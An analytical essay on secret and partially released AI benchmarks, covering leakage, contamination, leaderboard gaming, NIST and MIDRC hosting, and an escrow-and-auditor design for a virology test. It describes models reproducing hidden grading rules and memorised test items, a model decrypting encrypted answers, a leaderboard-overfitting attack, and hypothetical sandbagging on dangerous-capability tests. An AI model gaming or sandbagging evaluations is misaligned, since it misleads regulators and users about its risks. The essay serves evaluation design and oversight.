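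On August 3, five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) asked for public standards in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026). They argued that customers would plan around American models, or turn to Chinese ones, if officials could withdraw access without notice under secret rules. They cited the share price of one Chinese AI company, which roughly doubled after the June suspension, though share prices move for many reasons. The senators did not oppose restrictions on dangerous models.

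The senators asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) from an ability that makes a model too dangerous. They also asked whether outside experts could take part in the benchmarking. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, which would let officials explain the rules in public while keeping sensitive test details secret. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic uncertainties about which models the framework covers and who may read it.

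The dispute doesn't follow party lines. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a non-profit that wants enforceable AI rules, organised a joint letter in favour of publication whose signatories include the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more favourable to the order, and calls a government benchmark a sturdier basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order. That is a good argument for an official test, but such a test doesn't require secret rules.

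### What a developer can contest

A developer can refuse to hand over its model before release. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval, so officials can't cite the section as authority to block a release.

A developer can't refuse the label, according to Breaking Defense (2026). In the article, Christopher Koopman, head of the technology policy group Abundance Institute, warned that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". If the developer withholds the model, the NSA can presumably still test the version that customers use. The developer may never learn the model's score, since officials share assessments only as they see fit.

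The order provides no way to dispute a score. It doesn't require officials to notify the developer, consider its evidence or hear an appeal, and the senators asked the administration to explain what the process would be for each. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. The European Commission, by contrast, must let a developer reply to its findings before fining it.

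Large developers can still negotiate. They commented on the draft framework, and Anthropic spent 18 days in private talks with the Commerce Department over its two suspended models. Such talks depend on access to officials, so they help established companies most. They also produce no public reasons that another developer could cite in its own case.

A developer has a better chance in court if the government restricts its model. Section 5(c) prevents the order from creating new rights, but it doesn't remove rights under the Constitution or other laws. Just Security argues that judges would quickly stop a compulsory permit scheme with no basis in statute. The June suspension relied on export-control law, so a developer in that position would have to argue that this law doesn't authorize the suspension, while its product was off the market.

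The court in the Houston teachers' case objected to secret scoring because it had serious consequences, so a truly voluntary review would satisfy the court. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, and after the events of June, a developer may well feel unable to refuse. If officials ever use a classified score to delay or withdraw a model, the developer should at least be able to send an expert with security clearance to inspect the tasks and recompute the result.

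Even that would not correct a mistakenly low score. The developer has no reason to dispute one, and nobody else can, because the government doesn't publish which models it tested and decided not to cover.

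## Releasing part of a test, or releasing it later

The US government has kept its whole benchmark secret, but an evaluator can instead publish some of a test's questions, or publish all of them once it no longer needs them. AI evaluators often do one or both. This gives outsiders something to check. It also makes sense because even a secret test loses value the more it is used.

### How use exposes a secret test

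ARC Prize, a non-profit, runs a series of reasoning tests called ARC-AGI. Developers can record the questions sent to their models, so ARC Prize requires them to agree not to keep any data from the test. It still calls the tasks it uses on commercial models "semi-private" because it accepts that some may leak over time. It also doesn't let those models search the web, since a search query could reveal a task to outsiders.

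The rules for marking a test can leak, as well as its questions. Terminal-Bench gives AI agents tasks to do on a computer and marks the work with checks that the agents don't see. One task is to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, to list its instructions for this task, its answer included four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden checks. A musician might guess such ranges, so this example alone is weak evidence. But *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the model stated what appeared to be hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, and that its predecessor did so in only 1. An AI judge made these counts, and they don't show how the rules reached the model.

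Even if no question leaks, the scores give something away. Suppose that twenty models are equally able and each would answer half of all such questions correctly. On a test of 200 questions, luck typically moves a score by about 3.5 percentage points. If the models' mistakes are independent, the expected score of the best one is

50% + 1.87 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) ≈ 56.6%

where 1.87 is the average maximum of twenty draws from a standard normal distribution. A developer that tested twenty versions of a model and published only the best score would overstate its ability by about 6.6 points without having seen a single question. On a test for a dangerous ability, it would pick the lowest score, about 43.4%. The effect is smaller if the versions make the same mistakes, and four times as many questions would halve it. The evaluator can also remove the luck by testing the chosen version again on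 new questions.

A competitor can also use repeated submissions to raise its score deliberately. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack on a test with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and then answers each question the way most of the kept sets did. The kept sets are, on average, right slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. On a test with 4,000 questions, 1,000 random submissions should be enough to reach about 61%, though the attacker would still score 50% on new questions.

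### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no fixed list of questions to leak, because the users who vote on the answers write new questions every day. Developers could still benefit from repeated testing. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 243 models and about 2 million head-to-head contests. They found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 versions privately and Google tested 10.

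To see how much luck affected the ratings, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was unsurprising, but a company that could enter twice could keep the higher rating. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

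Singh and colleagues also simulated entering many versions, and the best rating rose with the number entered. But the paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The experiment with real models is therefore better evidence, although it involved only two pairs.

Testing also gave companies training data. A developer that runs its own model receives every question users put to it. The researchers estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data on the site and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. They also fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different shares of this data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks.

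The paper discloses that several of its researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The paper's main recommendations are to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Evaluators with secret tests could adopt both. Listing every attempt would not reveal any test questions, and readers who know that a score was the best of twenty can allow for luck.

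### Limiting what each score reveals

Under Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, the evaluator shows a competitor a new score only if it beats their previous best by a fixed margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Suppose a team's best score is 70% and the margin is one point. If the next entry scores 70.6%, the leaderboard still shows 70%, but if a later one scores 71.4%, it shows 71%. The team learns almost nothing from small changes in its score, so it can't build on those that are due to luck.

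The Ladder guarantees that the best score on display stays close to the true ability of the best entry so far, however cleverly the competitor uses earlier scores. With k entries and n questions, the error is very probably no larger than a constant times

(log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3)

On an ordinary leaderboard, an attack that submits random answers can produce an error that grows in proportion to √(k ÷ n), where k is the number of entries and n is the number of test examples. An error that depends only on the logarithm of k grows much more slowly, so a large test can remain reliable after a huge number of entries.

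AI tests are usually too small for the proof to be useful. With 200 questions and 20 entries, the exact formula allows an error of more than 50 percentage points at 95% confidence. The Ladder did better in practice than this worst case. In a simulated attack on 4,000 answers, it kept the error small, while scores on an ordinary leaderboard became badly inflated. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle contest, the ranking hardly changed. That contest had little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does no harm but not that it was needed.

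The Ladder also depends on knowing who is competing. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one competitor opens several accounts, the number of questions needed for the same accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes another method, the reusable holdout. The developer has an open set of questions and the evaluator keeps a secret set of the same kind. For each model, the evaluator's software compares the scores on the two sets. If the open score is 80% and the secret score is 79.5%, the software returns 80%, so the developer learns only that the two roughly agree. If the secret score is instead 62%, the software returns 62% plus a small random error. After a fixed number of these replies, it stops answering. The software also varies the cut-off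 for agreement at random, so that no single question has much effect on its replies.

The method guarantees that, with high probability, every reply is close to the model's true ability until the developer has overfitted too often. The number of replies can grow exponentially with the size of the secret set, as long as few of them involve overfitting. But the proof again needs a very large test, with more than a million secret questions to keep 20 replies within 10 percentage points of the truth at 95% confidence.

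Neither method helps if the developer has logged the questions, because both limit only what the developer can learn from the scores. They suit public contests with thousands of entries. An evaluator that tests a few dozen models a year can more easily limit each developer to one or two scored attempts per release and publish all the scores.

### Five ways to release a test

**A public sample.** An evaluator can publish a few questions and keep the rest private. *M-GATE* (2026), a private test of grammar and translation, plans to release 10 to 20 sample grammar questions for each language. The samples come from material that the evaluators wrote but never used for scoring, so they show the format without exposing a scored question. Readers therefore can't use them to find errors in the scored questions. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language-teaching skills, instead publishes all 1,000 of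 its tasks, with answers, and keeps back a similar set for detecting contamination later.

Test makers can release questions without the answers, as Kaggle's contests typically do. *QuArch* (2025), a test of knowledge about computer design, restricts access to its questions and encrypts the answers. Encryption keeps the answers out of text that developers gather from the web, but a model can sometimes decrypt them, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with BrowseComp. A developer that has the questions can also pay experts to answer them. QuArch therefore keeps another set of questions entirely private, and only models tested on that set can appear on the leaderboard.

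**Regular replacement.** ARC Prize releases a new version of ARC-AGI about once a year, so that leaked tasks from an old version matter less. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, publishes 498 questions, keeps 500 hidden, and holds another 672 in reserve to replace the hidden ones if they leak. The replacement is ready immediately, but 40% of the questions go unused unless there is a leak.

Some evaluators automatically build each new edition of a test from recent material. ArxivRollBench takes research papers from a six-month period, cuts them into fragments, and turns the fragments into questions about their order, missing words or what comes next. According to *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025), each edition uses the same procedure and covers the same eight fields, from physics to finance. The newest edition is 2026a.

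A new question may still be familiar to a model, because a recent paper can repeat an older one. *Uncheatable Eval* warns that a recent publication date doesn't prove that a test is uncontaminated. *Proof of Time* (2026) avoids most of this problem by asking models to judge research whose later citations and awards couldn't be known when the models' training ended, but the evaluator also has to wait for the answers. Automatic generation also works only where suitable material keeps appearing, and it would be hard to produce a sound test of virology troubleshooting this way.

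An evaluator can publish everything when it stops using a test. New York similarly lets exam companies file some test forms that few people took up to three years late. If the evaluator published a commitment at the start, outsiders can confirm that the released questions are the ones it used. They can then regrade old answers and look for faults.

Once a retired test is published, it should not be used again. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, researchers gave ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, one problem from the public programming test HumanEval. The model answered it, then wrote out the next four problems in order with their official solutions, reproducing even a spelling mistake. Across many such trials, it reproduced 96% of the test. When the researchers marked every reproduced question wrong, the model's average on 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%,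 and it dropped from first to last among four models. That correction is too harsh, because the model could probably have solved some of those questions anyway.

### What ARC-AGI and METR do

ARC Prize matches the secrecy of each set of tasks to its use. Anyone can download the public tasks. The semi-private set, which has 120 tasks for ARC-AGI-2 according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), is used to test commercial models and to rank entrants while a contest is running. A separate private set, which only a few trusted people can see, is used to determine the winners. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, 2026 is the last year the organisation will use that version in an official Kaggle contest.

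METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI agents work on their own, keeps most of its tasks private. Its best-known measure is the time horizon. A model with a two-hour time horizon is expected to succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The version of the measure introduced in January 2026 uses 228 tasks, of which 34 (about 15%) are public, each with a request not to train on it. To test open-source models, METR has to find a hosting company that will keep no data from the private tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR also adjusts its software for each new model on a small development set, and takes the result from a larger, separate set.

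Both organisations therefore rely on promises from the companies that run the models. ARC Prize also replaces its test every year, which limits the damage if a company breaks its promise.

### Comparing the public and hidden parts

A test with a hidden part has a built-in check for contamination, which the Canadian guidance also recommends. If the evaluator divides the questions at random, an honest model should do about equally well on both parts. Suppose that each part has 100 questions and a model scores 80% on the public part and 62% on the hidden one. The gap in standard errors, the usual unit for chance variation, is

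(0.80 − 0.62) ÷ √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 100 + 0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100) ≈ 2.9

A gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. With 25 questions in each part, the same two scores would differ by only 1.4 standard errors, a gap that would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

For this check, the number of hidden questions matters more than the proportion that the evaluator withholds. The table shows the same gap of 18 points on a test with 200 questions:

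| Public questions | Hidden questions | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 2.9 |
| 160 | 40 | 2.2 |
| 180 | 20 | 1.6 |
| 190 | 10 | 1.2 |

An evaluator that hides only 10% of such a test could easily miss even this much contamination. Detecting smaller gaps takes far more questions. For scores of 80% and 75% to differ by two standard errors, each part must have about 560 questions. An evaluator that checks many models should also require a larger gap, because about one in twenty uncontaminated models will exceed a cut-off of two standard errors by chance.

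The check also works in the other direction. If a developer had trained its model to fail the public questions on a dangerous-capability test, the model would score higher on the hidden ones. In either case, the evaluator should base its verdict on the hidden part, if that part is large enough to give a precise score.

METR's results show how hard a gap can be to interpret. When METR (2026) left out the public tasks, most models' time horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a few public tasks in machine-learning research. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and the model was also good at similar tasks elsewhere. METR's analyst suspected that a few tasks had simply had a large effect. METR had not divided its tasks at random, and all five tasks from one of its three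 sources were public, so the public and private parts tested partly different skills.

ARC Prize allows for such differences in difficulty. It verifies an outside entry only if the public and semi-private scores are within 10 points of each other for ARC-AGI-1, 3 points for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 points for ARC-AGI-3. The 3-point limit looks too strict. On a set of 120 tasks, luck typically moves a score near 50% by about 4.6 points, so an honest entry could easily fail.

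*Excess Separability* (2026) advises evaluators to set aside a random share of the questions when they build a test. This takes less work than writing a matching set later, as the makers of GSM1k had to do.

### When both scores rise together

Comparing scores on the public and hidden questions reveals contamination only if the contamination raises the public score more. If a developer trains a model on thousands of tasks that resemble both parts, both scores can rise together, as they did in the MuSR experiment. Withholding more questions would make the measured gap between the scores more precise, but the gap would still be close to zero.

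*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this kind of training "benchmaxxing", to distinguish it from training on the test itself. Evaluators can detect it by altering familiar tasks so that a memorised approach fails. A test called MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 programming tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the altered ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% and 62.5%. The changes may also have made the tasks harder. To separate the two effects, evaluators need scores from people, or from a model that has not trained on similar tasks.

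Just rewording questions is less effective. *CleanScore* (2026) describes a 2025 study of twenty ways to update a benchmark. In that study, no method that kept the questions' meaning gave significant protection across all the benchmarks. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and concludes that a private test deals with only one.

### What partial and delayed release cost

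| Release | What outsiders can check when the score comes out | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Public sample | Format and difficulty | Most errors stay hidden |
| Questions without answers | Whether the questions are clear | Developers can work out the answers |
| Regular replacement | Old versions, if the evaluator publishes them | New questions cost money, and scores are harder to compare |
| Freshly generated questions | The procedure | It suits only some subjects |
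| Publication after retirement | Nothing yet | Corrections come late |

Writing questions is expensive even for a well-known evaluator. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the people behind METR's original measure wrote that they had made as few tasks as they could while keeping the margin of error acceptable. An evaluator in that position can spare few tasks for publication, because each released task it can no longer trust makes its next result less precise.

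Replacing questions also makes scores harder to compare over time. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of programming agents, notes that fixed tests allow controlled comparisons but become more contaminated as they age. When METR increased its tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026, its estimates for existing models changed, which METR (2026) attributes mainly to chance and the new mix of tasks. The update raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. By May METR was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it released another update with much longer tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports.

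An evaluator can link two versions of a test by giving both to the same models. If several older models score 4 points lower on the new version, a new model's 65% on that version corresponds to roughly 69% on the old one. This method requires that the older models are still available and assumes that the old questions have not leaked. If the older models had trained on those questions, part of the 4-point difference would come from contamination, and the adjustment would add that part to the new model's score.

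Delay is the most serious drawback when a score affects safety. METR added results for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May. If an evaluator published its questions a year after testing Opus 4.5, an outsider who found a mistake in the answer key would be correcting the score of a model its developer had already replaced at least twice. The correction would still improve the next test. But if the mistake had made a dangerous model look safe, people would have been using that model for a year, and if it was open-weight, nobody could withdraw the copies.

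## Auditor-only access and escrow

Instead of waiting for a test's retirement, an evaluator can let a few trusted people look for mistakes in confidence while the test is still in use. People describe several different arrangements of this kind as "independent":

- A neutral host holds the test, runs it on the models that developers submit and publishes the scores.
- An auditor inspects a test that somebody else owns and runs.
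- An escrow holder stores a copy of the test and releases it only on conditions fixed in advance. The holder doesn't run the test and needn't understand it.

A host can keep its questions from developers for years, but outsiders may not notice if its answer key is wrong. An auditor can find the wrong answers but can't tell whether the evaluator later used the version the auditor approved. An escrow holder can prove which version the evaluator deposited, but not whether the answers are right. An evaluator that wants people to rely on a secret test therefore has good reason to use all three.

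### NIST's face recognition tests

NIST has for years hosted tests of face recognition software, which judges whether two photographs show the same person. NIST's *FRVT Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* opens the testing to any organisation worldwide for free. Developers send NIST their finished software, and NIST runs it on its own computers, using photographs that the developers never see.

According to *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), NIST and the developer first run the software on the same sample images and check that the outputs are identical. This protects the developer from a faulty installation. A similar check might have explained why Epoch AI got a lower score for o3 than OpenAI did, since it would have shown whether the two had run the same model.

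The software may use only the computer's main memory unless NIST permits more. If NIST catches the software trying to contact a server, it stops all of the developer's tests, deletes the developer's reports and may make the violation public. Each developer can submit software only once every four months, partly to limit how fast it can tune its software to the test. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a web page last updated in April 2025, gives the same limit.

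Developers learn what kinds of photograph to expect, such as visa photos and mugshots. One category is images of child exploitation, which NIST could not hand over in any case because possessing them is illegal in most countries. A host can thus test software on material that the software's developers must not have. Tasks about dangerous viruses raise the same problem.

NIST can publish detailed results without revealing any photographs. In December 2019, it published error rates by demographic group for nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers, based on more than 18 million images. The public could see which algorithms made more mistakes with some groups than with others.

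A host would find it harder to test the largest AI models this way, because it would need the models' weights and computers powerful enough to run them. The answer key is also harder to get right. Experts often disagree about virology answers, whereas two photographs either show the same person or don't. The face tests are good evidence that a host can keep test content from developers and still publish useful results, but not that a host can skip outside checks on a difficult answer key.

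### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST extended the approach to other kinds of AI. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) says that data providers submit a dataset that others can't get, along with a task to perform on it, and model providers submit models. NIST runs the tests, so the data provider learns how well the models perform its task without giving its data to the models' developers.

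NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, in which a model receives text and images and answers in text:

| Subject | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny devices that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking genetic variants | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | A cost based on missed events and false alarms |

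These are large tests. With 10,000 trials, chance typically moves an error rate near 10% by 0.3 percentage points, compared with about 2 points on a test with 200 questions.

NIST publishes the results of every system submitted and names the organisation that submitted it, so a developer can't enter several versions and show only the best, as companies did on Chatbot Arena. NIST also promises a summary report at least once a year. It will protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for material that is sensitive but not secret, according to its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*.

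The programme is too new to show how well this works. It started with results from a single model, and NIST scheduled the first evaluation period for August. NIST will accept very few additional tests and models in the first phase, though it eventually wants hundreds of tests. It warns against expecting scores on the present tasks to carry over to new ones.

The division of roles leaves two gaps. First, a company that is both a data provider and a model provider knows the answers to its own test. NIST could deal with this by naming the data provider beside each score and excluding that provider's models. Second, if a developer offers its model only through a remote connection, the questions have to leave NIST's computers.

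### Sequestered medical images

Medical AI has a much larger store of hidden test material. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), which the US government funds, began collecting images from hospitals in 2020 because of COVID-19. By February 2025, it had collected about 567,000 imaging studies. MIDRC publishes about 80% of its collection for developers to train on and holds back about 20% for testing. The Food and Drug Administration can use the hidden part when deciding whether to approve a medical AI product.

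To make the two parts comparable, MIDRC sorts patients by characteristics such as age, race, sex and COVID status, then divides each group in the same proportion. *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* reports 2,000 trial divisions of 5,000 patients. The two parts were generally more alike than after a simple random division, except in very small groups, such as the 17 patients recorded as American Indian or Alaska Native.

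MIDRC doesn't intend to use the whole hidden collection for any one test. It plans to draw a random sample that suits the product's purpose, and to give the developer only a summary of the results, without the result for each image. Repeated tests would still use up the collection. If 10,000 hidden images suit a product and each test draws 1,000, the share that at least one of k tests has used is, on average,

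1 − 0.9^k

which is 65% after ten tests. Reporting only summaries limits what a developer can learn from them.

A 2023 competition used MIDRC images that were not yet public. Teams wrote programs that estimated the severity of COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The organisers ran nine programs on 814 X-rays that the teams hadn't seen (Armato, Drukker and colleagues, 2025, *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge*). A team could enter up to three programs and didn't learn their final scores until the end. People who had helped to run the competition, seen the test images early or graded them could not compete, and neither could their direct reports.

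Three radiologists graded each test image, and the organisers published how closely they agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement between the sets of grades was only 0.68 to 0.74. The winning program's agreement with the combined grades was 0.885. This showed readers that the answer key was uncertain, without revealing any X-rays. AI evaluators could easily do the same by having two experts answer each secret question separately and publishing how often they agree.

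MIDRC withheld the test images from the public until the competition was over. This is close to escrow, except that MIDRC's own working group ran the competition. In escrow, a separate organisation controls the release, so the evaluator can't change its conditions afterwards.

### An escrow procedure for a dangerous-capability test

The invented procedure below is for the virology test with 200 tasks and a threshold of 60%. It involves the evaluator, the developer, a regulator, an escrow holder and several virologists whom the regulator picks as auditors.

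To deposit a test in escrow, the evaluator encrypts each task separately, together with its answer and rubric. It gives the encrypted files to the escrow holder and the keys to a second organisation, so that neither can read the test without the other. It also publishes a commitment for each task and signs a contract that fixes when the holder must release the files. If the evaluator deposited a good test but used a worse one, the transcripts of the run would reveal this, because their tasks would not match the deposited ones. The holder and the second organisation could secretly combine their files and keys to read everything, and might never be caught, so they should have different owners and no business with AI developers.

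After the deposit, an auditor draws 40 tasks at random and receives the files and keys for only those tasks. If the draw came first, the evaluator could take special care over the tasks it knew the auditor would see. If 10 of the 200 tasks are faulty, a sample of 40 has about a 10% chance of missing all of them.

Suppose the auditor finds that 4 of the 40 answers are wrong. The best estimate for the whole test is then 10%, but the true share could plausibly be between 2% and 18%. If a tenth of the key is wrong, a model that scores 56% would score about 62% with a corrected key, assuming it never gives the same wrong answers as the original key. The corrected score would be above the threshold, so somebody should check the other 160 tasks before the run.

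The regulator could give them to four more auditors, with 40 tasks each. This also helps to trace leaks. Suppose that a model can really solve 60% of the tasks, and that one auditor has passed 40 of them to its developer, which trains the model to solve only 30% of those. The overall score falls to 54%, below the threshold. But the gap between the leaked 40 and the other 160 is

(0.60 − 0.30) ÷ √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 160 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 40) ≈ 3.7

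standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance, and it points to one auditor. If a single auditor had read all 200 tasks, there would be nothing to compare.

An auditor could also approve tasks without reading them carefully. To detect this, the regulator can mix in a few extra tasks with deliberately wrong answers and see whether the auditor reports them.

Both the developer and the evaluator could cheat when the test is run. The developer hands over a fixed version of its model and could weaken it first. To check for this, the evaluator can give some of the tasks to the public version after release. If that version does much better, the developer has to explain why. The evaluator could run the test several times and keep the result it prefers. It should therefore notify the escrow holder before each run and deposit the transcripts immediately afterwards, so that a discarded run shows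 up as a notice with no transcripts.

Escrow doesn't reveal whether a developer has recorded the questions while running the model on its own computers. To find out, the parties need secure hardware or a host that runs the model in the developer's place. Outside evaluators also often have little time and limited access to the model (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). A low score may therefore only mean that the evaluator didn't elicit the model's full capabilities.

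The evaluator publishes the score, its uncertainty, the number of faults the auditors found, and a list of everyone who has seen the tasks. An auditor recomputes the score from the deposited transcripts, which would expose a false figure.

The developer might try to suppress the report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns about exit clauses, which let a developer keep adverse findings from the public and disclose only that a review took place. Before the run, the contract should therefore set the publication date and give the developer no veto. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR publish its Frontier Risk Report without their approval, after giving it non-public information to use in it. But METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers couldn't tell where something was missing.

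*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes publishing a standard statement of an evaluation's scope, overall result and limitations, and giving the assessed company the full report and record, including confidential information. Giving the company everything is reasonable for a review of its security, but the record of a held-out test contains the questions, so the company should get a version without them.

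A developer that believes the answer key is wrong could appeal its model's score by choosing an expert from a list that the regulator keeps. The expert would inspect the tasks and the graded answers in confidence, much as Detroit Edison proposed to its union. Because the expert might leak the tasks to the developer, each person's copy could have slightly different wording. If a later model reproduced the wording of one copy, that would show where the leak began. A developer could evade this check by paraphrasing the tasks.

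A developer won't appeal a score that is too low, so the regulator should automatically order the same review whenever a model scores just below the threshold, for example between 50% and 60%.

**Later release.** The holder publishes the harmless tasks after two years, or earlier if the evaluator retires the test. Dangerous ones go only to examiners the regulator has approved. The contract fixes the latest date, so the evaluator can't delay publication by keeping an old test in use. Anyone can then check the published tasks against the commitments. Outsiders can also check the auditors' work, and may find mistakes that the auditors missed or ignored.

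### Proposals of 2026

Proposals for outside assessment multiplied in 2026. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. To catch the mistakes in Humanity's Last Exam, an assessor would have needed the right to see the questions and answers. It also matters who pays the assessors and who can dismiss them.

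The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, for the classified tests under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It recommends that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These research organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work for government sponsors under long-term agreements. They already have secure facilities and cybersecurity experts, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

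This would remove the developers' influence but not the government's. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors the assessors, so they would be checking their own sponsor's test. An assessment by a centre with a different main sponsor would be more convincing.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to audits. Companies that opt in would pay it fees. An auditor would then have less reason to please a developer in the hope of another contract. The weakness is that a developer that expects a bad result can stay out unless a law or its customers require it to take part.

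Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been discussing an industry organisation that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private, member-funded organisation that oversees American brokerage firms under the supervision of a government agency.

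| Arrangement | Could assessors see test content? | Who pays? | Whom do they answer to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded research centres | They would need to, and have secure facilities | Federal government | Government sponsors |
| Evaluation clearinghouse | Accreditation rules could guarantee it | Companies that opt in, through the clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, under government oversight |
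| Industry testing body | Yes, as it would run the tests | Member companies, if it follows the financial model | Its board and a supervising agency, on the same model |
| Illinois audits, required from 2028 | Yes, if reasonably necessary for the audit | The developer | The developer as client, with a redacted report for the state |

The Illinois measure, the only one of these that is already law, gives auditors a legal right to see material but leaves the developer to hire them. The clearinghouse handles hiring better. A state could combine the two by keeping the right of access and having a public body assign the auditor. To cover held-out tests that belong to a third party, a bill would also need to give auditors access to the evaluator's files.

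### Who pays the auditor

Critics worry most about capture, where the assessor comes to serve the company it assesses. Anthropic conceded part of this point in September 2026. It announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, but said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

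Money is only one of the ties between evaluators and AI companies. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published an independence standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. No such standard can stop an evaluator from worrying that it will lose access to the next model if its report is harsh.

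Other critics object to the evaluators' beliefs. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much research on AI risk. This is a different kind of bias, which would make an evaluator too ready to find danger.

Audit firms want formal rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors under the White House's AI accord, which provides for independent assessments. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that without rules, careless firms will undercut careful ones. Both work for companies that sell audits and could gain from rules that keep out competitors, but the argument is sound because a developer that may choose its own auditor can choose an undemanding one.

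Neutral assignment and pooled fees deal with that problem. Waiting periods before an auditor may join a developer would deal with job offers, and a legal right of access would stop developers from shutting out harsh evaluators. None of these measures requires anyone to publish a test question. They can't produce an auditor with no interests, so the regulator should try to find auditors who don't gain from either verdict and publish any ties they still have.

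### Too few auditors and too many copies

Competent auditors may be scarce. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), and lawmakers are still learning what the work involves. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports doubts about both the science and the independence of evaluation.

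Checking an answer key is easier to staff than a full audit of a developer, because it mostly requires experts in the subject. A virologist who has never worked with an AI company can judge whether a virology answer is right. At half an hour per task, five virologists could check all 200 tasks in 20 hours each. Tests of AI agents take more work, since someone also has to check the grading software.

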